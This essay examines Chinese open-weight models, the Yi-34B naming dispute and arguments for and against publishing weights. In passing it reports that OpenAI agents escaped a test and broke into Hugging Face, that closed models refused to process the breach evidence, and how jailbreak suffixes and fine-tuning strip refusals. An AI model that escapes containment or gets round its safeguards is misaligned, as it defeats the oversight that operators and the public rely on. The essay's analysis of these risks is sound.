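01.AI, which the investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, released Yi-34B on 2 November that year. In *Yi* (2024), the company explains that it wanted a model large enough for complex reasoning that would still fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Stored at 4 bits each, 34 billion weights take up 17 gigabytes. DeepSeek, now one of the best-known Chinese developers, released a 67-billion-parameter model late in 2023.

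The table gives the developers' own scores where possible. The scores for InternLM and Llama 2 come from Bai and colleagues, and DeepSeek's comes from *The Fine Line* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models improve during training. The ranges for OpenAI's models cover the different scores that the Chinese developers list. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Licence | MMLU |
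|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | Aug. 2022 | 130 | 0.4 | 3 | Non-commercial research | 44.8 |
| ChatGLM-6B | Mar. 2023 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 160 | Research; commercial use after a questionnaire | 25.2 |
| Qwen-7B | Aug. 2023 | 7 | 2.4 | 340 | Alibaba's own | 58.2 |
| Baichuan 2-13B | Sept. 2023 | 13 | 2.6 | 200 | Research and commercial use | 59.2 |
| InternLM-20B | By Sept. 2023 | 20 | – | – | – | 62.1 |
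| Qwen-14B | Sept. 2023 | 14 | 3.0 | 210 | Alibaba's own | 66.3 |
| Yi-34B | Nov. 2023 | 34 | 3.1 | 90 | 01.AI's own, later Apache 2.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-72B | Nov. 2023 | 72 | 3.0 | 40 | Alibaba's own | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Late 2023 | 67 | 2.0 | 30 | – | about 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 | 2.0 | 30 | Meta's own; very large companies need permission | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Nov. 2022 | – | – | – | Closed | 68.5–69.1 |
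| GPT-4 | Mar. 2023 | – | – | – | Closed | 83.0–86.4 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Baichuan gives its 13-billion-parameter model a score of 59.2, but 01.AI's comparison gives the same model 55.0. Yi-34B and Qwen-72B led GPT-3.5 by at least seven points, more than that 4.2-point discrepancy. GPT-4 led both by roughly 6 to 10 points.

Yi-34B's MMLU score also overstates its ability. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, it solved 23% of the problems, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5 and 67% for GPT-4. 01.AI says it left most mathematics and code out of the training text because later training could add those skills. Yi-34B did beat GPT-4 on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, by 81.4 to 69.9.

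### More text per parameter

The clearest difference between GLM-130B and the models of 2023 is the amount of training text per parameter, which rose from about three tokens to between 30 and 340. Training Qwen-7B took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GLM-130B's total, but Qwen-7B scored 13 points higher on MMLU.

Yang, Li and colleagues offer part of the explanation. They tested copies of Yi-34B, DeepSeek's models and others saved at intervals during training. Scores on common-sense tests rose quickly over the first 300 billion tokens and then levelled off, while scores on MMLU and similar tests tended to improve later. GLM-130B's training had ended at 400 billion tokens, half of them Chinese, so it probably stopped before the point when these models learned most of what MMLU measures. Better filtering of the text must have helped as well, though nobody has separated its effect from that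 of longer training for these models.

Several developers trained on far more text than the amount that gives the best score for a fixed training budget. 01.AI puts that amount at around one trillion tokens for a model of Yi-34B's size and used three times as much. A larger model trained on less text would have scored better for the same training computation. But training is a one-time expense, and a smaller model costs users less every time they run it. This trade makes particular sense for an open-weight model, which other people will run on their own hardware.

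### A common design

Most of these models also had nearly the same architecture, or arrangement of calculations inside the network. Meta's Llama models, first released in February 2023, are transformers with a few changes to the original design, and they predict text from left to right as GPT-3 does.

One change concerns word order. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying a list of numbers from one (the query, *q*) with a list from the other (the key, *k*), and this calculation alone takes no account of where the tokens are. Llama uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each list by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R*ₘ* is the rotation for position *m*, then

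(R*ₘ* *q*)ᵀ (R*ₙ* *k*) = *q*ᵀ R*ₙ₋ₘ* *k*,

so the result depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where in the text they both stand. Llama also uses a simpler rescaling step, placed before each calculation to keep training stable, and a layer called SwiGLU, in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through. In the largest Llama 2 models, several attention calculations share the same keys, which saves memory. Yi-34B does this too, with 56 sets of queries but only 8 sets of keys.

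Bai and colleagues state that they adopted Llama's approach for Qwen, and they list a few modifications. Baichuan 2 uses the same kind of layer and rescaling as Llama, but its 13-billion-parameter version encodes token positions differently. 01.AI writes that Yi's code "is based on LLaMA's implementation". ChatGLM-6B is the exception because it kept GLM's blank-filling design.

The main advantage of copying Llama was probably compatibility. By mid-2023, programmers had written tools to compress, fine-tune and run Llama models, and people could use them on a new model with the same architecture from the day it was released.

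### Licences and business motives

The licences became more permissive over the year, at least for companies. GLM-130B's licence had banned commercial use. ChatGLM-6B's page now allows it free of charge after users complete a questionnaire. THUDM's *ChatGLM2-6B* lists a "More Open License" among its improvements over the first generation, which suggests that the earlier terms were originally stricter. Baichuan offered its second models for both research and commercial use. 01.AI wrote its own licence for Yi, but the download page for *Yi-34B* (2023) now lists the open-source Apache 2.0 licence.

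Meta had also moved from a research-only licence for the first Llama to one that lets most companies use Llama 2 commercially. After Llama 2 was released in July 2023, businesses that could use it would have had little reason to choose a research-only model of similar quality.

The firms' technical papers give several reasons for publishing weights, and most concern adoption. Alibaba wanted to offer models at "developer- or application-friendly scales". 01.AI described language models as the next computing platform and said Yi would let developers build applications on it. It recommended the 34-billion-parameter version to small and medium-sized businesses in particular. Baichuan presented its models as a good base for specialised products in medicine and law, and hoped outside researchers would help make them safer.

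None of these papers explains how giving a model away would earn money, but some of the companies' other choices suggest that a free model could attract developers who might later pay for a stronger one, or for the computers to run it on. Zhipu published the small ChatGLM and sold access to the large one. Alibaba's page for the free Qwen models advertised its paid cloud service, which ran "in-house versions" that the company did not describe. Alibaba also had an interest in open models because its cloud division led the funding round that valued 01.AI at $1 billion.

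### The dispute over Yi-34B

Soon after Yi-34B came out, a developer with the username ehartford wrote to 01.AI's team on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The developer thanked the team for an excellent model and pointed out that it used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". These tensors are named blocks of weights in the model file, used for the rescaling steps in each layer. Llama calls them "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm", and Yi called them "ln1" and "ln2".

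The complaint was practical. Software finds weights by name, so tools written for Llama did not work with Yi. Another user, chargoddard, published *Yi-34B-Llama*, a copy with Llama's names restored, which standard Llama code could load.

01.AI copied Llama's architecture but trained its own weights from scratch. Yi-34B has 60 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers. No published Llama model has those dimensions, so 01.AI could not simply have copied Meta's weights into it. Yi-34B also has its own vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice the size of Llama 2's. 01.AI built its own training data by running English and Chinese web pages through a long series of filters.

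Press coverage soon turned the story into an accusation of concealment. Richard Lin, 01.AI's open-source director, replied on Hugging Face that the team had renamed the tensors during experiments and forgotten to change them back. He called it "an oversight", apologised and promised to restore Llama's names. The company denied any intention to hide the source, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. It told Chinese media that Yi drew on leading public results and on the proven structure of GPT, TechNode (2023) reported.

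Lin's explanation is plausible, because renaming two tensors would have hidden very little from anyone who compared the published files with Llama's. The criticism that 01.AI should have credited Llama from the start is stronger. An entrepreneur who spoke anonymously to the South China Morning Post compared crediting Llama to citing a research paper. 01.AI has since added a credit and an explanation to its repository, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*.

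Some users also suspected that the new names were meant to avoid Llama 2's licence, which forbids using Meta's materials to improve other language models and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. One user argued that "Llama Materials" include Meta's code as well as its weights, so a model that runs on this code must follow the licence. Ehartford answered that the licence covers the trained weights and that nobody owns an architecture. A contributor to Hugging Face's software then pointed out that its version of the Llama code was not under Meta's licence, so the renamed Yi could run without Meta's code. That largely answers the objection for users, but it doesn't settle whether 01.AI worked from Meta's code during development. JosephusCheung asked again in a later thread, *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, and the Yi team replied that it had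 explicitly used Llama's architecture but that Yi was not a derivative of Llama.

### How much Yi owed to Western openness

In February 2024, the *New York Times* used Yi as its main example of Chinese reliance on American AI. In a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, the newspaper said that some of Yi's technology came from Llama and that 01.AI had "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data".

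EleutherAI replied that this misread the Hugging Face discussion. Meta had invented none of the parts that distinguish Llama 2 from the original transformer. Google researchers introduced SwiGLU in 2020 and the key-sharing method in 2023, and Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, introduced rotary position embeddings in 2021. Meta published neither its training code nor its training data, and EleutherAI considers the data the main reason language models differ. EleutherAI publishes open models, so it has a stake in the argument, but these facts are easy to check in the research literature.

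GLM-130B already used rotary position embeddings and a layer much like SwiGLU in August 2022, six months before the first Llama. Chinese developers were evidently able to find and combine these parts without Meta's help.

Still, Llama saved 01.AI some work, and the company credits it with reducing "the efforts required to build from scratch". Because Meta had already tested the design at 65 billion parameters, other developers also avoided some of the failed trials that had taken the GLM-130B team months. If Meta had published only its research paper, 01.AI could have copied the design but would have had far fewer ready-made tools. Yi therefore depended heavily on published research, some of it Chinese, and less on Meta's release of weights. The architecture doesn't show whether a developer trained on the outputs of Western models, and it is unrelated to the reliance on American chips.

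Developers who fine-tuned Llama itself depended on its weights much more directly. In a comparison by Yang, Xiao and colleagues, one such model, Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B, which adapted the first Llama for Chinese, scored 38.8 on C-Eval, ten points more than the original Llama of the same size. Baichuan's first 13-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, scored 52.4, so new training brought a much larger gain for Chinese-language work than adapting Meta's weights. Even so, programmers mostly turned to Meta's models when OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). DW reports that Qwen has since overtaken Llama in downloads.

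## The case for publishing weights

In their paper's ethics statement, GLM-130B's developers defended their decision to publish the model. Zeng and colleagues accept that people could use a language model for telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and personal harassment, but argue that wide access is still safer than restricted access. They write that "only governments and large corporations" can afford pre-training, and that "there is no guarantee" that such rich organisations will do no harm. If outsiders can't examine these models, people may not realise that a language model helped to harm them.

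Researchers who have the weights can generate as much text as they like and use it to develop programs that detect machine-written text. They can also inspect the calculations behind a biased or false answer. These countermeasures help less against models that stay secret, since a detector built on GLM-130B's output might miss text from a different model.

Zeng and colleagues tested GLM-130B for social bias, hate-speech detection and toxic output, all in English. They report less bias and toxicity than in comparable models and attribute this to its bilingual training, although the models differed in many other ways. Anyone with the weights could repeat these tests or run them in Chinese.

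### Marginal risk, step by step

The ethics statement includes no estimate of how much harm the release might add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a method for estimating this, drawn from computer security. The method compares a release with what people could already do using closed models or older tools such as web search. Most of the paper's 25 authors are academics, but some work for Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

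The method has six steps. Suppose, for example, that a fraudster in late 2022 gets hold of GLM-130B and uses it to write spear-phishing emails, which are scam messages tailored to the recipient.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is someone with little skill who picks the victims and leaves the writing to the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Phishing was common long before language models, and fraudsters could write the messages themselves or copy old ones.
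3. List the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already filter out many scam messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. GLM-130B would have made the text very cheap. At the running costs that Rethink Priorities estimated for a model of this size, a dollar pays for about 3,000 emails of 200 words. But the fraudster would still have to find addresses, get past the filters and collect the money, and could have used GPT-3 or BLOOM instead.
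5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Email providers, for instance, could use language models to spot scams.
6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumes that writing is a small part of the cost of phishing and that filters still work when every message is different.

On these assumptions, GLM-130B added very little to the risk of phishing in 2022. It was also awkward to use, because it only continued texts or filled in blanks and needed at least four graphics cards. Its one advantage for a fraudster was that OpenAI could not notice suspicious use and cut off access, as it could with GPT-3. The size of that advantage depends on how well a closed provider's monitoring works, and Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to check this instead of assuming it.

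Nobody seems to have measured the effect, though. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed Julian Hazell's 2023 study of AI-written phishing and found no analysis of whether open models would help such emails get past existing defences. They reviewed seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete, but they stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong. Advocates of publishing weights also sometimes forget that a lack of good evidence that a release is dangerous is not evidence that it is safe.

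The method doesn't always favour publication. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two kinds of misuse, and rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. They rated the second risk higher because users can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, get around its filters and run it on a laptop or phone.

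They also acknowledge that their method provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and can't cover unforeseen risks. They left out AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative.

### The US government's conclusion in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used similar reasoning in a July 2024 report for the White House. It supported making the key components of powerful models widely available because this would help small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals (NTIA, 2024). According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting the publication of weights and recommended that the government monitor the marginal risks instead. FedScoop reported that the agency also wanted the government to be ready to act if the risks grew.

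This was a judgement about the models of 2024. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that it had "relatively little insight" into future models and that measuring marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult". The agency's policy of watching and then acting can inform decisions about later models, but nobody can recall a model that is already out.

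### Competition, privacy, languages and research

If the marginal risk is small, even modest benefits justify a release. Companies mention competition more than any other benefit. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, or about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. A start-up that builds on published weights avoids that expense and can switch to another model if a supplier raises its prices.

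In August 2026 the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, asked the White House not to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. A few days later Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta sent their own letters, warning that premature regulation would stifle competition and push innovation overseas, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. These companies have commercial reasons to say so. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the economic benefits of open weights were "largely undocumented", and they didn't expect open weights to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power.

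They also argue that open models make the system less fragile. If thousands of products rely on one closed model, they may all fail in the same way, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws exposed computers around the world because so many used the same few processor designs. Companies can modify an open model, so their products should vary more. This seems right, but products built on the same open model can still share a hidden flaw.

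The privacy argument is simpler. A hospital or bank that runs the model itself can keep its records in-house. Users who rent the model from a hosting company lose much of this benefit, but they can at least choose the host.

Open weights also let people adapt models to languages the big developers neglect, as they did with Llama for Chinese. Training a model from scratch worked better for Chinese, but few language communities have a company like Baichuan to pay for it.

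Some safety research is impossible without weights. Kapoor and colleagues list work on how a model's internal components explain its behaviour, on watermarks for machine-written text, and on how little fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's safety training. They also cite a 2023 study by Andy Zou and colleagues, who looked for strings of text that make a model answer requests it should refuse. Zou's team used the weights of open models to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting strings also worked on closed models, whose developers could then start fixing the weakness. However, attackers can use the same method on open weights to find ways around the safeguards of closed models.

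This is a less clear argument for publishing the *strongest* models. Much of the research on the list used GPT-2 or other models that were small even at the time, and researchers can often use an old model to study how transformers work. Studying a behaviour that appears only in very capable models requires access to one, but a developer could also give the weights to selected researchers, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Zeng and colleagues' applications for that model went unanswered, which shows why outsiders may not want to depend on such arrangements. Weights alone are also not enough to answer some questions, such as how a bias in the training data affects the finished model.

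### Tang and Delangue in 2026

Jie Tang, who led the GLM-130B project with Yuxiao Dong and founded Zhipu, made the same general argument four years later about much stronger models. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, he wrote that frontier intelligence should not belong only to a few people, and that a few rules should not be able to take it away at any moment. He argued that real safety comes from open building, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The full text is in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) ("Zhipu founder Tang Jie issues internal letter").

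Zhipu's licences have also become more permissive. GLM-130B's licence allowed only non-commercial research, whereas Tang promised to release GLM-5.2 under the open-source MIT licence, which lets anyone download, run and sell the model.

Tang also wrote that safety measures must become stronger as models do, and that Zhipu plans to spend on the scale of ten billion, presumably yuan, to understand how models reach their decisions. But he didn't name any ability that would lead the company to withhold a model's weights, even though the same letter announces work on systems that train themselves and rewrite their own code. Zhipu also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

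The letter also says that AI must serve China's national strategy, which fits awkwardly with its promise that Zhipu's achievements will belong to all humanity. The Chinese government may not share Tang's view of openness. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) pointed out that Reuters had just reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models.

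Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts more weight on who controls AI. Begeek's *Pourquoi l’IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer* (2026) reports his warning in July 2026 that it would be a problem if AI became the playground of four or five giants. The next month he told CNBC that Chinese laboratories progress quickly because they build on each other's published work, while the big American ones are "building in silos". He also points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed American models refused to process the evidence. The refusals came from a rule meant to stop attackers, which Hugging Face could not change.

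*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) notes that this view is convenient for a company whose whole business is hosting open models. Tang also has a commercial interest, because Zhipu sells access to its models. Neither interest makes the arguments wrong, but both men would probably favour openness even if the risks were somewhat larger than they think.

### Does the argument still work for stronger models?

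Critics object that reasoning that was sound for a GPT-3-class model may fail for a stronger one. GLM-130B could write a scam email, which almost anyone could already do. A model that can break into a well-defended network, or guide a beginner through the difficult steps of making a pathogen, would give people an ability that very few now have, so the same six steps could lead to the opposite conclusion. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

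Kapoor and colleagues' own work allows for this objection. Their low rating for automated vulnerability searches assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In 2024 they knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose. By 2026 GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in SaferAI's tests of cyber and biological tasks, so Kapoor and colleagues' rating needs to be redone.

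Delangue, who supports open weights, argues in reply that defenders also get stronger tools, and that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. He is probably right about hospitals, at least in the short run, though large software companies can often fix a flaw for all their users at once.

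Others say that restrictions would not work. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying one on a large scale, and that if the United States banned open models above some size, another country would eventually train and release one. But that could take a year or more, and defenders could use the time to repair their systems. Even if withholding weights is futile, it doesn't follow that publishing them is good.

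A stronger reply goes back to the GLM-130B ethics statement. AI powerful enough to be dangerous in the hands of a criminal is also more dangerous in the hands of a government or company that nobody can check. Lambert expects states and other institutions to decide that such tools can't be left to one or a few firms. On this view, more powerful models increase the risks of both publishing weights and withholding them, so their growing power can't settle the question by itself. The argument depends on open weights reducing the power of those few firms, which is doubtful if the firms also own most of the computers needed to run the models.

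### What would have to be true

For any particular model, the case for publication depends on several facts:

- The model adds little to what attackers can already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary software. This must remain true after they have fine-tuned it.
- If it does add something, defenders gain at least as much from it, and can act on it before attackers do.
- Researchers, companies and speakers of neglected languages need the weights of this model, and could not get most of the benefit from a weaker one or from supervised access.
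- People outside a few large organisations can afford to run and adapt the model, so that publishing it actually spreads power.
- Withholding it would gain little time, because someone else would soon publish an equally capable one.

The low marginal risk of GLM-130B was nearly enough on its own to justify publishing its weights in 2022. If a model gives attackers a serious new ability, supporters of publication would have to show either that defenders benefit more or that concentrated control would do more harm.

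## The case for withholding the weights of dangerous models

Most people who want developers to withhold weights object only to models above some level of ability, which models like GLM-130B don't reach. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out this view in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which appeared in the same year as the first wave of Chinese open models. They wrote that publishing models had so far done much more good than harm, and they did not claim that any existing model was too risky. They worried that later models might help people make biological weapons or attack power grids. Their examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In their view, the developer of such a model should keep it closed at first, and could publish it later if society became better able to cope with the danger.

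### Why a release is permanent

The case for withholding weights starts from the fact that a developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall published weights. If it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, waiting delays the benefits, while a mistaken release could leave the danger in place indefinitely.

Publishing a corrected version of a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem, because people can keep using the old one. People usually want software updates, which protect them or make the program work better. But Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a language model often removes something the model used to do. Users who liked that function have a reason to keep the old version, and attackers have a stronger reason to keep it.

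A company that runs a model on its own computers can still limit misuse after launch. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can close accounts, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Such controls are far from reliable. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for all their users, which they couldn't do for copies on other people's machines.

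A downloaded model has only the protections its developer built into it, and users can remove those. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a separate safety filter, which users could switch off by deleting one line of code. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but fine-tuning can remove them, and Seger and colleagues estimate that a graduate-level machine learning course teaches enough to fine-tune a model. An attacker could also fine-tune a model to add a dangerous skill that the developer left out, although this requires suitable data.

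All this costs far less than building a model. Seger and colleagues add that an attacker may need only a few answers, because one serious flaw in a power company's software could be enough.

The best published model, with whatever fine-tuning an attacker can afford, sets a minimum for what attackers can do. A stronger release raises that minimum, and nothing lowers it again. Defenders can only reduce the damage a given ability does, for instance by repairing the software it would be used against. The argument for withholding weights therefore applies mainly to the *first* open model with a dangerous ability, because a second one that is no better adds little risk.

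### Attack and defence

Supporters of open weights often compare them to open-source software such as Linux, where publishing the code helps defenders find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues doubt that the comparison holds, and use an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to explain why. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on several things:

- whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway
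- how well each side can use it
- how many people will help to look for solutions
- whether the solutions work
- how easily they spread

Ordinary software does well by these standards, and language models do worse. Attackers often find software flaws anyway, and a patch usually removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. With language models, researchers often can't tell which part of the model causes a bad behaviour, their fixes tend to be partial, and nobody can push an update to downloaded copies. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use.

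This analysis covers flaws in the model itself, not flaws the model finds in other software. If a model can find a hole in a web browser, the browser's maker can use the model to find the same hole and close it with an ordinary patch. No comparable patch exists for a new pathogen, since vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute. The case for withholding therefore seems stronger for biological abilities than for hacking, although the public dispute in 2026 has been mostly about hacking.

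### Access without publication

Seger and colleagues still want some outside access to models, and they propose several ways to get much of the benefit of openness at lower risk.

In a staged release, a developer offers increasingly powerful versions of a model through its own service and watches how people use each one before releasing the next. Having to add many safeguards between stages suggests that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, because users could remove those safeguards.

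With a research API, the developer keeps the weights but gives trusted researchers more access than ordinary customers get, such as fewer limits on fine-tuning. But some work on a model's internal calculations needs nearly full access. For this, developers could give the weights to people they have vetted and put a unique fingerprint in each copy so that leaks can be traced. Meta limited its first Llama model to approved researchers, and the weights leaked onto the public internet a week later.

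These arrangements let the developer decide who gets access. Seger and colleagues expect companies to favour researchers who serve their commercial interests, and suggest that an independent body decide instead.

Some developers of open-weight models now accept much of this reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) states that release is irreversible and proposes asking both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. The company, which publishes the Inkling models, supports staged releases and wants to find out whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

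### Time to prepare

Withholding a model's weights can be useful even if someone else will publish a similar model later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, and described this lag as "preparation time". During those months, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model without the same safeguards.

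This works only if finding a flaw, writing a patch and installing it all fit within the lag. Suppose the lag is five months, and finding a flaw and writing the patch take one month each. A customer whose software updates itself would be protected in time, but a hospital that needs six months to test and install the patch would be exposed for three months after the lag ends.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it gave selected defenders access under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That count doesn't measure protection, which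 depends on how many users had installed the repairs before attackers got a similar model.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights later that month. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

### The least restrained developer

Attackers need only one published model. If several developers can build a model with some dangerous ability, and developer *i* would publish its weights at time *tᵢ*, attackers get them at

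*T* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *tₙ*).

Withholding a model's weights delays *T* only if the developer would otherwise have been the first to publish, and only until another developer publishes.

The problem gets worse as more developers catch up. If five laboratories each have a 20% chance of deciding that their model is safe to publish, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In practice, laboratories watch each other and see much of the same evidence, so their decisions aren't independent, but the outcome still depends heavily on the least worried of them.

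No single government controls all the developers of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *is open source ai really the dangerous path* notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the French company Mistral are mostly outside Washington's reach, and concludes that there is "no single kill switch to throw". However, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought China might soon tighten its rules.

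Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The delay gave Z.ai time to run tests, but most organisations would need far more than two weeks to repair their systems.

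*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. This would give honest users a better choice, but an attacker could still choose the capable model with the weakest protections.

### SaferAI and Anthropic

SaferAI judges models by their safeguards as well as their abilities. As Henry Papadatos put it, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." On this view, an open model some months behind the strongest closed model can be the more dangerous of the two.

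Saxe makes a similar argument about organised crime in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Criminals with a private copy of GLM-5.2 could direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of an attack, from breaking in to spreading across the victim's network. Anthropic has documented attackers using its models this way. It could do so because the attackers were using its service, whereas Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies of its model.

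In a September 2026 report for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but has suggested safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

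Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 points on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Any rule that kept models like GLM-5.3 off the market would protect Anthropic's sales. The Next Web also notes that Anthropic's main complaint about open weights was at first intellectual property theft and later safety.

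These are good reasons to check Anthropic's claims against other sources. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found 12 days earlier that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AISI and Thinking Machines Lab, which itself publishes open models, agree with Anthropic that releasing weights is irreversible.

### Objections and replies

**There is no agreed threshold for restricting open models.** AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if good evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The record since 2023 gives this argument some support. Seger and colleagues advised developers to assume that the next generation of models could cause extreme harm, but declined to predict that it would. A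 year later, the US government still found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

The usual reply is that regulators who wait for proof of harm will act only after the weights are out. Seger and colleagues want developers to gather the evidence before release, by having testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Tests can distinguish between models of similar general ability. GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, but in Z.ai's own tests it scored 54.4% to Kimi K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software. A rule based on such a test could block the release of GLM-5.3 and allow that of Kimi K3. Someone would still have to choose the cutoff, and there is no obvious place to set it.

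In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that withholding weights concentrates power by letting a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier and what research is allowed. Seger and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that publishing weights does little to give the public a say in how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it. It can even strengthen the original developer, which can adopt outsiders' improvements and hire the people who made them. They prefer to spread power through regulation, citizens' assemblies and more democratic company structures.

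They are probably right that downloading a model gives people little influence over AI policy. But none of their remedies gives a business or a university a model that its supplier can't take away. Seger herself, who now works at the Tony Blair Institute, said in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models was that they could prevent a mass concentration of power. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez reject the choice between a few dominant laboratories and unchecked release, and look for ways to combine safety with decentralised innovation.

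**Defenders need these models too.** Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help. The intruders were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test, so keeping a model's weights closed had not made it safe. Supporters of withholding can answer that trusted defenders should get access to closed models with fewer restrictions, as they did under Project Glasswing. That helps organisations approved before an attack starts, but many small ones won't have approval by then.

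A Lawfare commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle." It assumes that everyone will eventually have a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk, and urges governments to improve cybersecurity instead. This is a good argument against relying on permanent secrecy, but a weaker one against delaying access, because improving cybersecurity takes time.

### When withholding would be justified

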